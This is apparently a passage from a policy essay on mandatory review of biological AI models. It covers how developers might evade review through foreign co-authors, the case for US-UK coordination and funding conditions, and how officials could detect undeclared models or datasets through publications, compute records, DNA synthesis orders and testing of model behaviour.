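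That count is more than two years old, and nobody appears to have repeated it. The newer survey that Chan and colleagues cite found tools in 76 countries. It doesn't show that the American share has fallen, because it includes many small tools and did not count authors in the same way.

Having a US author on a project also doesn't give the US government control of the model. If the university group had a co-author in Germany, that person might be able to publish the weights from a German server. The law could require the American university to keep control of the weights as a condition of taking part. Without such a rule, the easiest way to avoid review would be to have a foreign colleague publish them.

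Whole laboratories would be less likely to move. A professor has students, equipment and grants in one place, and a few weeks' delay is a weak reason to emigrate. A start-up with rented computers could move more easily. No study seems to have measured either effect for biological models, so claims that review would drive research abroad, or that it wouldn't, are mostly guesses. The risk would grow if more models required review or reviews became slow.

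Bloomfield and colleagues want governments to align their rules so that developers can't simply choose the country with the weakest ones, which they say has been a problem in encryption and data privacy. But they think the leading AI countries should put effective evaluation ahead of international uniformity. The United States and Britain would be a natural pair to start with, since CAISI and the British institute already test chatbots together and recently assessed the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model.

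Congress could also extend the law's reach abroad by making review a condition of federal support for models built with foreign partners. The July 2026 research policy stops federal support for certain risky experiments both in the United States and abroad, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). A funding condition would not affect a laboratory that takes no American money.

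### Finding an undeclared model

If the university group had not sent in the form, officials would probably still find out about its model when it published a paper, since academics want credit for their work. RAND's planned observatory could spot the paper automatically, and the White House science office is to convene a group to monitor AI in biology, including purely computational research. But by then the weights might be public. The law would depend more on deterrence, such as a loss of federal funding for the university, than on catching models before release.

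Records of computing power would not reveal much. At full speed, 64 A100 chips could train this model in about ten weeks, though in practice training might take two or three times as long. A cloud company has many customers of that size and can't tell from the chips alone whether they are training a model on viruses or on weather. Smaller tools would be even harder to notice. The coding agents in Muthupandiyan and colleagues' study needed one modest chip for half a day. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black warn in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that such agents could help people build or modify harmful biological tools.

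If officials can test a model, its behaviour can provide evidence about whether its developers described their training data accurately. A model whose developers say they left out human viruses should be bad at ranking mutations in those viruses. If it does well, either the declaration is false or the model learned more from other data than expected. Good performance wouldn't prove that the developers used restricted data, since public viral sequences might produce the same result, but it would justify asking for the training records.

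A model built in secret is therefore likely to stay secret if its makers are competent and never publish it. Mandatory review would do little to stop a hostile government or a careful criminal group from building one. It would mostly prevent legitimate scientists from publishing a finished model that such people could use. That may be the more common danger, because many biological models are published and few people have the skills to build the best ones.

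Undeclared datasets may be easier to trace than undeclared models, because producing the data requires laboratory experiments. To measure thousands of variants of a viral gene, a laboratory usually has to order a lot of synthetic DNA. Certified suppliers must keep records, and an investigator with legal authority to search those records could compare a laboratory's orders with the datasets it had declared. This check would miss a laboratory that made its own DNA or bought it from an uncertified supplier.
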